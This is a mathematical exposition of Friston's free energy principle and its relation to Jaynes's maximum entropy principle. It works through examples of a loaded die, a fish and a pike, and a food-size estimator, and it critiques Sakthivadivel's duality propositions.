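# Free energy minimisation as an objective for agents, and why it amounts to maximising entropy under constraints

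## Surprisal, entropy and the two principles to be compared

The free energy principle is a mathematical description of systems that stay distinct from their surroundings, such as cells, animals and brains. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed it in the mid-2000s as a theory of the cerebral cortex. He and his colleagues have since extended it to living things, and then to anything that persists. Under the principle, such a system behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy, which measures how badly a belief about the world fits a model of the world together with what the system has just observed.

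Minimising free energy can also be described as maximising entropy under constraints. Of all the beliefs that satisfy its constraints, the agent holds the least committed ones, meaning those with the greatest entropy, or widest spread. A bacterium and a chess player then have the same objective and differ only in their constraints: the model each has of its world, the boundary around it, the states it must stay in, and what it prefers.

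*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "belief" only for a probability distribution, and sets aside the everyday sense in which a belief has a content that may be true or false. A belief in the technical sense requires only a physical state that encodes the parameters of a distribution over something else, so a system without a mind can have one.

### Five definitions

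The surprisal of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, −ln p, measured in nats. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 0.693 nats, and a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.605. Much of the literature uses the term "surprise" for this quantity, which need not involve any feeling. Surprisal depends on the probability distribution used, and so on the kind of agent. In Friston's (2010) example, being out of water is surprising for a fish but not for most other animals.

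Entropy is average surprisal. For a belief q over hidden states s, it is H(q) = −Σ q(s) ln q(s). A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a two-headed coin has none.

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio of one distribution to another, Σ q(s) ln [q(s)/p(s)], with the average taken under the first. It is 0.368 from the nine-in-ten coin to the fair coin and 0.511 in the other direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The difference between the entropies of the two coins is also 0.368. When the second distribution is uniform, the KL divergence always equals the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of the first, so maximising entropy is the same as staying as close as possible to uniform.

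A generative model is a joint distribution p(o, s) over observations o and the hidden states s that cause them. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) gives the example of a farmer who judges soil quality by the crops. To put numbers on this example, suppose the soil is good with probability 0.6, and good soil gives a high yield 80% of the time and poor soil 30%. The model then assigns probability 0.48 to good soil with a high yield and 0.12 to poor soil with a high yield.

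The posterior is the distribution over hidden states given the observation. After a high yield, the farmer divides each joint probability by their sum, 0.60, and the probability of good soil rises from 0.6 to 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. That sum, p(o), is the part of Bayesian inference that can be hard to compute. It has two terms here, but it would have more than a million with twenty yes-or-no hidden causes. Variational free energy entered statistics as a way to avoid computing it.

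### Jaynes's principle and a loaded die

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the maximum entropy principle in 1957. It applies when the available information fixes certain averages but does not determine the probabilities. Under the principle, one chooses the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that reproduce the averages, because any other choice would assume some regularity that the information does not support.

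Jaynes's own illustration, from lectures at Brandeis in 1962, is a die about which a person knows one thing: over many throws the average number of spots was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. What probability should the person give to each face on the next throw? Write J(x) for the constraint function, here just the number of spots x, and c for the level at which its average must stay, here 4.5. The distribution of greatest entropy always has the form

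q(x) = exp(λJ(x)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one and λ is the Lagrange multiplier, a single number adjusted until the average comes out at c. (Physicists usually write exp(−λJ), which flips the sign of λ and changes nothing else.) The numerical solution in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* is λ = 0.371. The table sets the resulting belief beside a fair die and beside a rival belief that also averages 4.5.

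| Belief | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 3.5 | 1.792 |
| Average 4.5, greatest entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.5 | 1.614 |
| Average 4.5, six singled out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.498 |

The third belief fits the known average, but it requires assuming that the six is special and that nothing distinguishes the other faces from one another, which an average of 4.5 alone doesn't support. The second belief doesn't single out any face in this way, because each extra spot multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 1.45, which is e raised to the power λ.

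When the multiplier λ is 0, the constraint has no effect and the die is fair. As the required average c approaches 6, λ grows without limit and the probability of rolling a six approaches 1. Gottwald and Braun set the average to 2 instead, which makes λ about −0.63 and the probability of rolling a one about 0.48. The multiplier also gives the rate at which entropy changes with the required average. Near an average of 4.5, raising it by 0.1 lowers the entropy by about 0.04 nats.

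A weak constraint should likewise leave a belief nearly as spread out as before. Jaynes (1968) checks this in *Prior Probabilities* on a problem from physics. An impurity atom can sit at any of many sites x along a crystal, and X-ray experiments show that it is slightly more likely to be at some sites than others, with an average of 0.3 for cos(kx), where k is a fixed number. Given this constraint, the belief of greatest entropy implies an average of 0.48 for sin²(kx), compared with 0.50 when there is no information. If the measured average of cos(kx) had been 0.95, the implied average of sin²(kx) would have been 0.09.

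The best reason to maximise entropy, rather than some other measure of spread, is that it reflects how many different sequences of throws produce a given set of frequencies. For long sequences, the logarithm of that number, divided by the number of throws, approaches the entropy of the frequencies. In a hundred throws of the die, the frequencies in the second row of the table can arise in roughly a hundred thousand times as many ways as those in the third, and this ratio grows exponentially with the number of throws.

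A real die may not behave as the second row predicts. Jaynes illustrates this with Mr. A, who knows two averages, and Mr. B, who knows a third as well. If Mr. A's distribution already implies the third average, its multiplier is zero and the distribution does not change. If the third average contradicts the other two, no solution exists. Ordinarily it does neither, and Mr. A's predictions will keep failing for as long as the experiment runs, because he has left out a constraint that affects the results.

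Jaynes counts this as the method's great merit. Around 1900, Willard Gibbs's statistical mechanics, in effect a maximum entropy calculation with a fixed average energy, gave wrong heat capacities for real substances. The missing constraint turned out to be that energy comes in discrete levels, so the failure was an early clue to quantum theory.

The same history can raise doubts about applying the rule to agents. If adding a constraint can fix any mismatch with the data, the rule by itself never fails, and a theory built on it has empirical content only to the extent that researchers specify the constraints in advance. Defenders of the free energy principle accept something very close to this. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the principle describes it as mathematics, no more falsifiable than calculus, and says the testable claims are in the particular generative models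 that researchers build with it.

The counting argument in the die example also assumes that the six faces are equally probable before the constraint is applied. If there is reason to start from another distribution, the rule is to minimise the KL divergence from that distribution, subject to the same constraints. Continuous quantities always require a choice of starting distribution, because a belief spread evenly over the side length of a square is not spread evenly over its area. Jaynes concedes that maximum entropy alone does not determine which of the two to treat as uniform. "Least committed" therefore always means least committed relative to a baseline that somebody has to supply.

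### Thermodynamic and variational free energy

In thermodynamics, free energy measures how much of a system's energy can do work. If all the molecules in a box move to the left, they can drive a turbine, but if they move randomly with the same total energy, only part of that energy can do work. For a system at constant temperature and volume, that part is the Helmholtz free energy, E − TS, where E is energy, T is temperature and S is thermodynamic entropy. A gas with 1,000 joules of energy and an entropy of 2 joules per kelvin has a free energy of 400 joules at 300 kelvin.

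Variational free energy, F, has the same form. It is the average energy of a belief minus the belief's entropy, where "energy" means the negative logarithm of the generative model's joint probability. For the farmer who has just seen a high yield, good soil has an energy of −ln 0.48 = 0.734 and poor soil an energy of −ln 0.12 = 2.120. These energies are pure numbers, not amounts in joules. No temperature multiplies the entropy term, and a fall in F does not represent a flow of heat. A brain may burn more or less glucose when it lowers its variational free energy.

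Gottwald and Braun argue that the name "free energy" covers two ideas that share a form. The first is free energy from constraints, which is Jaynes's principle. If one fixes the average energy of a gas and maximises entropy, the multiplier on energy is, up to sign, the inverse of the temperature; the Helmholtz free energy is a special case. The second is variational free energy, which began as a way to compute posteriors. One adjusts a trial distribution until it fits the joint probabilities as closely as possible, and F measures the remaining error. Gottwald and Braun point out that other error measures could reach their minimum at the same distribution.

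They also show that the two expressions are formally identical if the energy is defined as the negative logarithm of the joint probability. The equivalence is therefore algebraically sound, but it doesn't settle whether an agent that minimises F is trading energy against uncertainty in any substantive sense, or whether F is just a convenient score for a belief that Bayes' rule would give anyway.

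### From statistics to everything that persists

The mathematics came from physics through machine learning. In *The history of the future of the Bayesian brain*, Friston (2012) credits Geoffrey Hinton with the decisive step of recognising that the variational methods Richard Feynman had used in statistical physics could also turn intractable Bayesian inference problems into optimisation problems. Hinton and Drew van Camp published a variational method of this kind in 1993. Two years later Peter Dayan, Hinton and colleagues described the Helmholtz machine, a neural network with one pathway that infers hidden causes from inputs and another that generates inputs from hidden causes. It learns by lowering variational free energy.

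Friston was working in London near Hinton's research unit. By his own account, which he warns is anecdotal, he wrote Hinton some notes on how a biological system might minimise free energy, never heard back, and published them about four years later as *A theory of cortical responses* (Friston, 2005). The paper starts from the premise that the sensory brain has evolved to infer the causes of changes in its inputs.

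By 2010 Friston was applying the idea to biological agents in general. An animal survives by staying within a limited range of states, so its entropy, which is its average surprisal over the long run, must stay low. A fish that often left the water would have high entropy and would soon die.

This does not contradict the maximum entropy reading, on which entropy should be as high as the constraints allow, because the two claims are about different distributions. The fish keeps the entropy of its observations over a lifetime low. At any given moment, it should also keep the entropy of its belief about what it cannot see, such as where the pike is in the murky water, as high as the constraints allow.

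From the 2010s onward, Friston and others recast the principle as general physics, applying it to any "thing" with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings and through which it interacts with them. The encyclopedia entry lists quantum states, rocks, trees and societies. The claims about thermodynamics also changed. In 2010 Friston wrote that biological systems "somehow manage to violate" the fluctuation theorem, a generalisation of the second law of thermodynamics. Ramstead and colleagues, including Friston, now reject the claim that living systems resist the second law, and say that these systems obey it exceptionally well while keeping their structure.

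The explicit link to Jaynes is recent. Dalton Sakthivadivel worked on it in 2022, and in 2023 Ramstead and colleagues set it out as a duality between two points of view. In the first, the system's internal states encode a belief about its surroundings, and that belief minimises free energy. The second is that of an outside observer, who describes the system's own states by the distribution with the highest entropy, subject to the constraints that make the system the kind of thing it is.

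## How perception and action lower variational free energy

Variational free energy depends on a belief, a generative model and an observation. An agent can change any of these. Changing the belief is perception, changing the model is learning, and changing the observation is action. For a belief q(s), a model p(o, s) and an observation o, the definition is

F[q] = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)],

where E_q means the average over hidden states, weighted by the belief.

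Consider again the fish that cannot see the pike in murky water. Suppose its model gives a probability of 0.5 to a pike being near. A shadow crosses the water with probability 0.8 if a pike is near and 0.2 if not. The fish sees a shadow. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for a shadow with a pike and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for a shadow without one. If the fish ignores the shadow and keeps the belief (0.5, 0.5), then

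F = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.916 nats.

The total probability of the shadow, p(o), is 0.5, so the posterior is (0.4/0.5, 0.1/0.5) = (0.8, 0.2). With that belief, both ratios of belief to joint probability equal 2, so F = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. This equals the surprisal of the shadow, −ln 0.5, and no other belief gives a lower free energy.

### Three ways to write F

Separating the two logarithms in the definition gives the form that resembles thermodynamics, average energy minus entropy:

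F = E_q[−ln p(o, s)] − H(q).

The other two forms come from splitting the joint probability. It equals the posterior times the probability of the observation, p(s|o) p(o), and substituting this gives

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o),

which is the divergence of the belief from the posterior plus the surprisal. The joint probability also equals the likelihood times the prior, p(o|s) p(s), and this gives

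F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o|s)].

The divergence from the prior is called complexity, and the average log-likelihood is called accuracy. A belief has low free energy if it makes the observation probable while staying close to the prior. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) justifies the complexity term on the practical ground that moving a belief away from the prior discards some of what the agent had already learned.

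The table gives every term for three beliefs the fish might hold after seeing the shadow. The first number in each belief is the probability of a pike.

| Belief | Average energy | Entropy | Divergence from posterior | Complexity | Accuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 1.194 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0) | 0.916 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

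Being certain of the pike gives exactly the same free energy as ignoring the shadow. Certainty has the lowest average energy of the three beliefs, so a fish that minimised only average energy would always be certain of the single most probable state. The entropy term prevents this, which is why the example can also be treated as an entropy maximisation problem. In the third form, moving from the posterior to certainty improves accuracy by 0.277 nats but adds 0.500 nats of complexity.

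### Why F is never below the surprisal

The second form shows that F exceeds the surprisal by a KL divergence, so F is an upper bound if KL divergences are never negative. The proof takes one line. For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1. Applying this to x = p(s|o)/q(s) and averaging under q gives

−KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] = E_q[ln (p(s|o)/q(s))] ≤ E_q[p(s|o)/q(s)] − 1 ≤ 0.

Variational free energy F equals surprisal only when the belief is the posterior. With discrete observations, surprisal is never negative, so F, which is at least as large, isn't either. With continuous observations, a probability density can exceed 1, and then both surprisal and F can be negative.

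The usual argument for minimising F, that it spares an agent the long sum behind p(o), holds only if the agent restricts itself to simple beliefs. For an arbitrary belief, the average in F has just as many terms as that sum. Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *The free energy principle for action and perception*, describe the two common restrictions, which are to treat the hidden variables as independent of one another or to make the belief Gaussian. Either restriction may exclude the true posterior, in which case the lowest attainable F is greater than the surprisal.

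De Vries calls this remaining gap a "solution cost" and argues that F measures performance better than surprisal does, because it covers both the quality of the model and the computation needed to use it. F does reflect the quality of the model together with the accuracy of the belief, so a slightly worse model with a good approximate belief can have a lower F than a better model with a poor one. But it is doubtful that F covers computation, because the gap measures how wrong the belief still is when inference stops, not the time or power spent getting there. An agent that reached the exact posterior after a week of computation would have no gap.

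### Perception: changing the belief

Perception changes neither the observation nor the model, so the surprisal stays the same. The fish can lower its free energy by at most 0.223 nats, which it does by moving its belief from (0.5, 0.5) to the posterior. As Buckley and colleagues point out, perception gives the organism an estimate of its surprisal but does not reduce it.

When the hidden state is continuous, an agent can start from a guess and improve it step by step, instead of finding the posterior by division as the fish can with two hidden states. *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) uses the example of a simple organism that estimates the size s of a food item from the light o it reflects. The prior over size is Gaussian, with mean 3 and variance 1. The amount of light depends on the item's area, so in the model o is Gaussian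 with mean s² and variance 1. The organism observes o = 2. From the light alone, it would estimate a size of √2, about 1.41.

Let the belief be a narrow Gaussian with mean m. Its average energy is then close to the energy at m, which is, apart from constants,

E(m) = (m − 3)²/2 + (2 − m²)²/2.

Each term is a squared prediction error divided by twice the relevant variance. One compares the estimate with the prior, and the other compares the observed light with the light that an item of size m should reflect. The organism lowers the energy by moving m downhill, in proportion to

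(3 − m) + 2m(2 − m²).

The factor 2m is the rate at which the predicted light changes with size.

Bogacz starts the estimate at the prior mean, m = 3. An item of that size should reflect 9 units of light, so the sensory error is 2 − 9 = −7, and multiplying by the slope of 6 gives a pull of −42. The prior exerts no pull yet because the estimate equals its mean. With a step size of 0.01, the estimate moves from 3 to 2.58 and the energy falls from 24.5 to 10.9. At the next step, the prior pulls the estimate upwards with a strength of 0.42 and the light pulls it downwards with a strength of 24. The estimate settles near 1.57, where the two pulls are equal at 1.43 and the energy is 1.13.

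The variances determine how much each error affects the estimate. If the light receptor were noisier, with a variance of 100 instead of 1, the same observation would move the estimate only to 2.71.

Bogacz also shows that a small network can carry out this calculation. One node holds the estimate and two others hold the errors, and each node changes its activity using only the signals that reach it. Because these changes are local, the cortex might work this way, though their locality doesn't show that it does.

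Entropy plays a smaller part here than the general formula suggests. Buckley and colleagues show that the best variance for a narrow Gaussian belief is the reciprocal of the energy's curvature at the mean, about 0.085 for the food item. They then treat the entropy term as a constant and minimise the energy alone. Bogacz also ends up minimising the energy alone, by shrinking the belief to a single point. In this widely used version of the theory, entropy affects how wide the belief is but not where it is centred, so describing free energy minimisation as entropy maximisation explains little about the estimate itself.

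### Learning: changing the model

An organism that meets many food items can also adjust its model. Bogacz applies the same downhill rule to the mean of the prior. After the item above, the mean should move from 3 towards 1.57, but only slightly. With a learning rate of 0.01, it moves to 2.986. The steps must be small because the aim is low surprisal averaged over many items, and a model that fitted the latest item perfectly would do badly on the next. In the long run, the prior mean fluctuates around the average estimated size, and the prior variance around the average squared deviation from it.

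Learning can lower the surprisal as well as the gap between it and the free energy. Suppose the fish sees so many shadows that its prior probability for a pike rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of a shadow is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and its surprisal falls from 0.693 to 0.301. Because probabilities add up to one, the surprisal of clear water rises from 0.693 to 1.347, so the change lowers average surprisal only if shadows are common.

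The same measure can compare whole models. De Vries compares two models of a coin on a run of seven tosses with four heads. The first has a prior concentrated near a heads probability of one in six, and the second has a broader prior with a mean of 0.38. The run has a probability of 0.00046 under the first model and 0.0048 under the second. These correspond to surprisals of 7.7 and 5.3 nats, so the second model is better by more than 2 nats.

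If the beliefs are only approximate, learning that lowers F is guaranteed to lower only an upper bound on the surprisal. The surprisal itself may not fall, because the change to the model may only have made the posterior easier to approximate.

### Action: changing the observation

The fish could also swim to where there is no shadow. Under its original model, in which a pike is as likely to be present as not, the probability of clear water is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, the same as for a shadow, so both observations have a surprisal of 0.693. Once the fish has updated its belief, F is the same in both places, so minimising free energy gives it no reason to move, even though moving may save its life.

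If the prior probability of a pike is instead 0.1, a shadow has a probability of 0.26 and a surprisal of 1.347, while clear water has a probability of 0.74 and a surprisal of 0.301. The fish can now lower its free energy by 1.046 nats by reaching clear water. The water, the pike and the rule of minimising F are the same as before, but the model now gives a higher probability to the observation that is better for the fish. A goal can enter the calculation of F only as a high probability within the model.

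*An active inference implementation of phototaxis* (2017), which models an agent that steers by light, describes perception as reducing the divergence term and action as reducing the surprisal. This is slightly simplified, because a new observation also changes the posterior, and therefore the divergence. When the fish reaches clear water, it still assigns a pike the probability of 0.308 that was right for a shadow. Its F drops at once from 1.347 to 0.814, but falls to 0.301 only after the fish revises that probability to 0.027.

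Buckley and colleagues built a simulated agent that shows the whole cycle of perception and action. The agent moves along a line on which the temperature falls with distance from a central point. It senses the temperature and how fast that is changing, and it controls its own velocity. The temperature at each point is constant, but the agent's model assumes that temperature drifts by itself towards a desired value of 4. The agent starts where the temperature is 20 and cannot move for the first 25 units of time. It infers the temperature correctly when it is given much more confidence in its senses than in its model, but with equal confidence in both, its estimate ends up between 20 and 4.

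Once the agent can act, it moves to reduce the mismatch between the temperature change it senses and the change it has inferred. It moves until the sensed temperature is 4, when its estimate agrees with both its senses and its model. Inference lowers free energy first, and movement then lowers it further. To choose a direction, the agent must also know how its velocity affects what it senses, and Buckley and colleagues build this knowledge into the agent.

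Animals may do something similar through reflexes. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026), the brain predicts the bodily sensations that an action would produce, and reflexes make the predictions come true by contracting muscles or releasing hormones. The theory then needs no separate account of rewards or utility, because the predictions play the same role.

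Putting goals and facts into one distribution can distort an agent's beliefs. While the temperature agent cannot move, its estimate is wrong because it treats the temperature it wants as evidence of the actual temperature. The fish has the same problem. If pike are in fact near half the time, a prior of 0.1 leads the fish to put the chance of a pike after a shadow at 0.308 instead of the correct 0.8, and a fish that underestimates danger this much may not live long.

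Learning can also undermine the agent's goal. An agent stuck at a temperature of 20 could lower its free energy by adjusting its model until it predicted 20. It would then stay there, even if the heat was killing it. To prevent this, learning must leave the part of the model that encodes the goal unchanged while correcting the rest. In Buckley and colleagues' simulation, the desired temperature is a fixed number.

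### What minimising F leaves open

The best-known objection to the theory is that if organisms only wanted to avoid surprise, they should find a dark room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has recently repeated this objection, and *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of the textbook of that name, gives the standard reply that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) makes the reply more precise. Natural selection and experience give an agent prior beliefs, including an aversion to dehydration and low blood sugar, and most agents with such beliefs would find a long stay in a dark room highly surprising.

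The reply is correct. As the fish example shows, whether staying or leaving gives the lower F depends on the probabilities in the model. But the reply works only if the model is already in place. A creature whose model gave darkness a probability of 1, and which never left its dark room, would have a surprisal of zero, lower than any human could achieve. If the model were also chosen by minimising F, this creature's model would be preferred. The creature is ruled out because it would starve, but starvation affects its free energy only if the model includes it. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the model when they list, as an implicit assumption, that an organism's built-in expectations help it to survive.

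*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) reaches a compatible result by comparing agents with and without preferences. Free energy is lowest when an agent's beliefs match its environment and, if the agent has preferences, when it also gets the outcomes it prefers. Knowing only that an agent minimises free energy is therefore not enough to predict what it will do.

An agent with a complete model still needs a way to choose between plans. F takes an observation as its input, and the agent doesn't have its future observations yet. It can only predict them, and there is more than one reasonable way to score a prediction. Suppose the fish whose model gives clear water a probability of 0.74 can choose between two routes, one that is certain to lead to clear water and one that leads to clear water with probability 0.74 and otherwise to a shadow.

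The fish could choose the route with the lower average surprisal, which is the certain route, at 0.301 against 0.573 for the uncertain one. Or it could choose the route whose predicted observations diverge least from those its model expects. That is the uncertain route, whose probabilities match the model exactly, so its divergence is zero against 0.301 for the certain route. Both scores equal ordinary surprisal when the outcome is certain. Otherwise, the divergence is lower than the average surprisal by the entropy of the predicted observations, so using the divergence means valuing a spread of outcomes for its own sake.

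Kenny argues that the free energy principle does not specify which objective an agent should use for the future. The usual choice is expected free energy. Kenny prefers a divergence between the agent's predictions and its model, and finds that this divergence differs from one version of expected free energy by an entropy term.

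## Why minimising free energy maximises entropy at a fixed average energy

Once the fish has seen the shadow, the belief that minimises F is the posterior. The posterior also has the greatest entropy of all beliefs with the same average energy, so it solves the kind of problem Jaynes set with the loaded die.

The posterior minimises F, which is average energy minus entropy. A belief with the same average energy as the posterior but more entropy would have a lower F, so no such belief exists.

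This argument starts from the posterior and shows that it has the highest entropy of any belief with the same average energy. Jaynes's method instead starts from a constraint on average energy and derives a belief, which is the posterior only if the constraint fixes the average energy at the posterior's own value.

### From a constraint on energy to the posterior

Let the constraint function be the energy, J(s) = −ln p(o, s). For the fish, J is 0.916 if a pike is near and 2.303 if not. The problem is to maximise H[q] while keeping the average E_q[J] at a level c and making the probabilities add up to one. With one multiplier for each condition, this means finding the stationary point of

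H[q] − λ(E_q[J] − c) − α(Σ q(s) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each q(s) to zero gives

−ln q(s) − 1 − λJ(s) − α = 0.

The terms that do not depend on s only rescale the answer, so

q(s) = exp(−λJ(s)) / Z(λ) = p(o, s)^λ / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(o, s)^λ.

The minus sign in front of λ follows the physicists' convention, so a positive λ favours the states that the model makes more probable.

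To check that this is a maximum, take any rival belief r with the same average energy c. Substituting the formula for q into the KL divergence gives KL[r ‖ q] = λc + ln Z(λ) − H[r], and substituting it into the entropy gives H[q] = λc + ln Z(λ). Therefore

H[q] − H[r] = KL[r ‖ q].

If another distribution has the same average energy as q, its entropy equals q's entropy minus its KL divergence from q. A KL divergence is never negative, so no such distribution has more entropy than q.

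The only constraint when minimising F is that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative of E_q[J] − H[q] to zero under this constraint gives the same equation as before, with λ = 1. The solution is p(o, s) divided by its sum over hidden states. That sum is p(o), so the solution is the posterior, p(s | o).

For the fish, the joint probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so the odds of a pike are 4^λ to 1. The table shows how the belief changes with λ.

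| λ | Belief (pike, no pike) | Average energy c | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.5 | (0.67, 0.33) | 1.378 | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.194 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | (0.94, 0.06) | 0.998 | 0.224 | 0.774 |

At λ = 0 the energy has no influence and the belief is uniform. At λ = 2 the fish is as confident as if it had counted its prior and the shadow twice each. As λ grows without limit, the fish becomes certain of the pike and the average energy approaches 0.916, the lowest value any belief can give. A negative λ would favour the less probable state and push the average energy above 1.609.

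Only one value of c gives the posterior. A fish whose average energy had to be 0.998 would hold the highest-entropy belief at that level, but its F would be 0.774 instead of 0.693. Maximising entropy at a fixed average energy therefore gives a family of beliefs, and the posterior is the one with λ = 1.

The table also shows that minimising F can lower entropy, which falls from 0.693 to 0.500 when the fish's belief moves from (0.5, 0.5) to the posterior. This is consistent with the derivation because the two beliefs have different average energies, and the posterior has the greatest entropy only among beliefs with the same average energy.

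With two hidden states, though, only the belief (0.8, 0.2) has an average energy of 1.194, so there are no other beliefs to compare it with. To see the maximisation, suppose the shadow might also come from a heron. The prior is 0.5 for a pike, 0.25 for a heron and 0.25 for neither, and a shadow appears with probability 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. The joint probabilities are then 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the posterior is (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

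| Belief (pike, heron, neither) | Average energy | Entropy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4/7, 2/7, 1/7) | 1.312 | 0.956 | 0.357 |
| (3/7, 4/7, 0) | 1.312 | 0.683 | 0.629 |
| (5/7, 0, 2/7) | 1.312 | 0.598 | 0.714 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.609 | 1.099 | 0.511 |

The first three beliefs have the same average energy, so they differ in F by as much as they differ in entropy. The second and third each rule out a possibility that the model and the shadow leave open. The uniform belief has the most entropy of the four, but its higher average energy more than cancels the advantage.

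### Choosing the level by Legendre duality

We can minimise F in two stages. For each average energy c, we first find S(c), the greatest entropy that any belief with that average energy can have. We then choose the c that makes c − S(c) smallest, and this smallest value is the lowest possible F.

The slope of the curve S(c) is the multiplier λ. Near the uniform belief the slope is close to zero, so the fish can lower its average energy while losing almost no entropy. As average energy falls further, each equal reduction loses more entropy. Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, average energy falls by 0.416 and entropy by 0.193, so F falls. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, average energy falls by 0.196 and entropy by 0.277, so F rises. F is lowest where the slope is 1.

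A Legendre transform describes a curve by the slopes of its tangents instead of by its points. Here it connects the greatest entropy at each level to the sum Z(λ):

−ln Z(λ) = min over c of [λc − S(c)],

S(c) = min over λ of [λc + ln Z(λ)].

The first line solves the problem when λ is known, and the second when c is known. At λ = 1, Z is p(o), so the first line gives the surprisal, which is 0.693 for the fish. For c = 0.998, the minimum in the second line is at λ = 2 and equals 1.996 − 1.772 = 0.224, the entropy in the table.

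The same relation gives the level that corresponds to the posterior. Since F at the posterior is both the surprisal and the average energy minus the entropy,

c = −ln p(o) + H[p(s|o)].

For the fish this is 0.693 + 0.500, which comes to 1.194 when the terms are added before rounding. To set the constraint at this level in advance, the fish would have to know the surprisal and the entropy of its posterior, and the surprisal is the quantity that makes inference hard. The 1.194 is therefore a result of the calculation, whereas the average of 4.5 in the die problem was measured.

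The short proof at the start also applies to agents that can hold only simple beliefs. A simple belief that minimises F has the greatest entropy of all the simple beliefs with the same average energy, although it may not have the form p(o, s)^λ. This is trivially true for the point estimates in Bogacz's model of the food item, because they all have the same entropy.

### Sakthivadivel's two propositions

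*Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes the free energy principle as dual to constrained maximum entropy, with the generative model supplying the constraints. In *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation*, Kearney (2026) uses this duality to connect the principle to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.

*Towards a Geometry and Analysis for Bayesian Mechanics* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) contains the fullest attempt at a proof. It considers a physical system with a boundary. The states outside the system correspond to s, and its internal and boundary states together correspond to o.

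He claims in Proposition 4.1 that a belief minimises free energy if and only if it maximises entropy under the constraint E_q[J] = 0, where J(s) = −ln p(o, s). To prove this, he reverses the sign of the free energy and observes that the result has the form of a constrained entropy. He then derives Corollary 4.1, which states that the best belief is q(s) = exp(−J(s)) = p(o, s).

The fish cannot meet this constraint, because its average energy is at least 0.916, even when it is certain of the pike. No belief has an average energy of zero, so there is no belief of greatest entropy to choose. The same is true of any model with discrete states, unless the model gives probability 1 to a single combination of observation and hidden state. The corollary fails for a related reason. The values of p(o, s) are 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 0.5, so they are not a belief until the fish divides them by p(o).

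Reversing the sign of F gives −F = H[q] − λ(E_q[J] − c), with λ = 1 and c = 0. With λ fixed at 1, maximising this expression over q without constraining the average energy gives the posterior for any c, because c only adds a constant. The average energy is therefore 1.194 whatever the value of c, and holding it at another level would require changing λ.

With continuous states, a probability density can be greater than 1, so J can be negative and an average of zero may be attainable. Zero is still the wrong level in general, because whether the average is zero depends on the choice of unit, and such a condition can't be what makes a belief correct. For example, the maximum entropy distribution for a positive quantity with a known mean m is exponential, and its average of −ln p is 1 + ln m, which is zero only when m is about 0.368. If a waiting time has this distribution and a mean of 22 seconds,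 the average is about zero when time is measured in minutes but 4.09 when it is measured in seconds.

Sakthivadivel anticipates part of the difficulty. He describes the corollary as a special case in which the system is in perfect harmony with its environment, and says strict equality holds only if the free energy and the surprisal are both zero. He also calls the free energy functional in Proposition 4.1 heuristic, because it compares a distribution over outside states alone with one over outside, internal and boundary states together.

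That last caveat is stricter than it needs to be. Once o has a definite value, p(o, s) is a positive function of s, and Gottwald and Braun show that F naturally extends the KL divergence to functions that do not sum to one. The minimum of F, 0.693 for the fish, is then minus the logarithm of the sum of p(o, s) over s. The functional is sound, but it should not be expected to reach zero.

Proposition 4.2 replaces the joint probability with the posterior. The constraint function becomes J(s) = −ln p(s|o), and its average must equal the surprisal, −ln p(o). Sakthivadivel concludes that the best belief is the posterior.

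The fish can meet this constraint, but doing so gives it the wrong belief. The new energies are 0.223 for a pike and 1.609 for no pike, and the required average is 0.693. The only belief with that average is (0.66, 0.34), for which λ is about 0.48. The correct belief, (0.8, 0.2), has an average energy of 0.500, which is the entropy of the posterior. The proposition is therefore correct only when the posterior's entropy equals the surprisal. One such case is a fish for which a shadow has probability 0.5 whether or not a pike is near, so that seeing a shadow gives it no information about the pike.

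The proof also has a smaller error. After the change of sign, the surprisal has the opposite sign from its sign in F. This doesn't affect which belief minimises the expression, because the surprisal does not depend on q.

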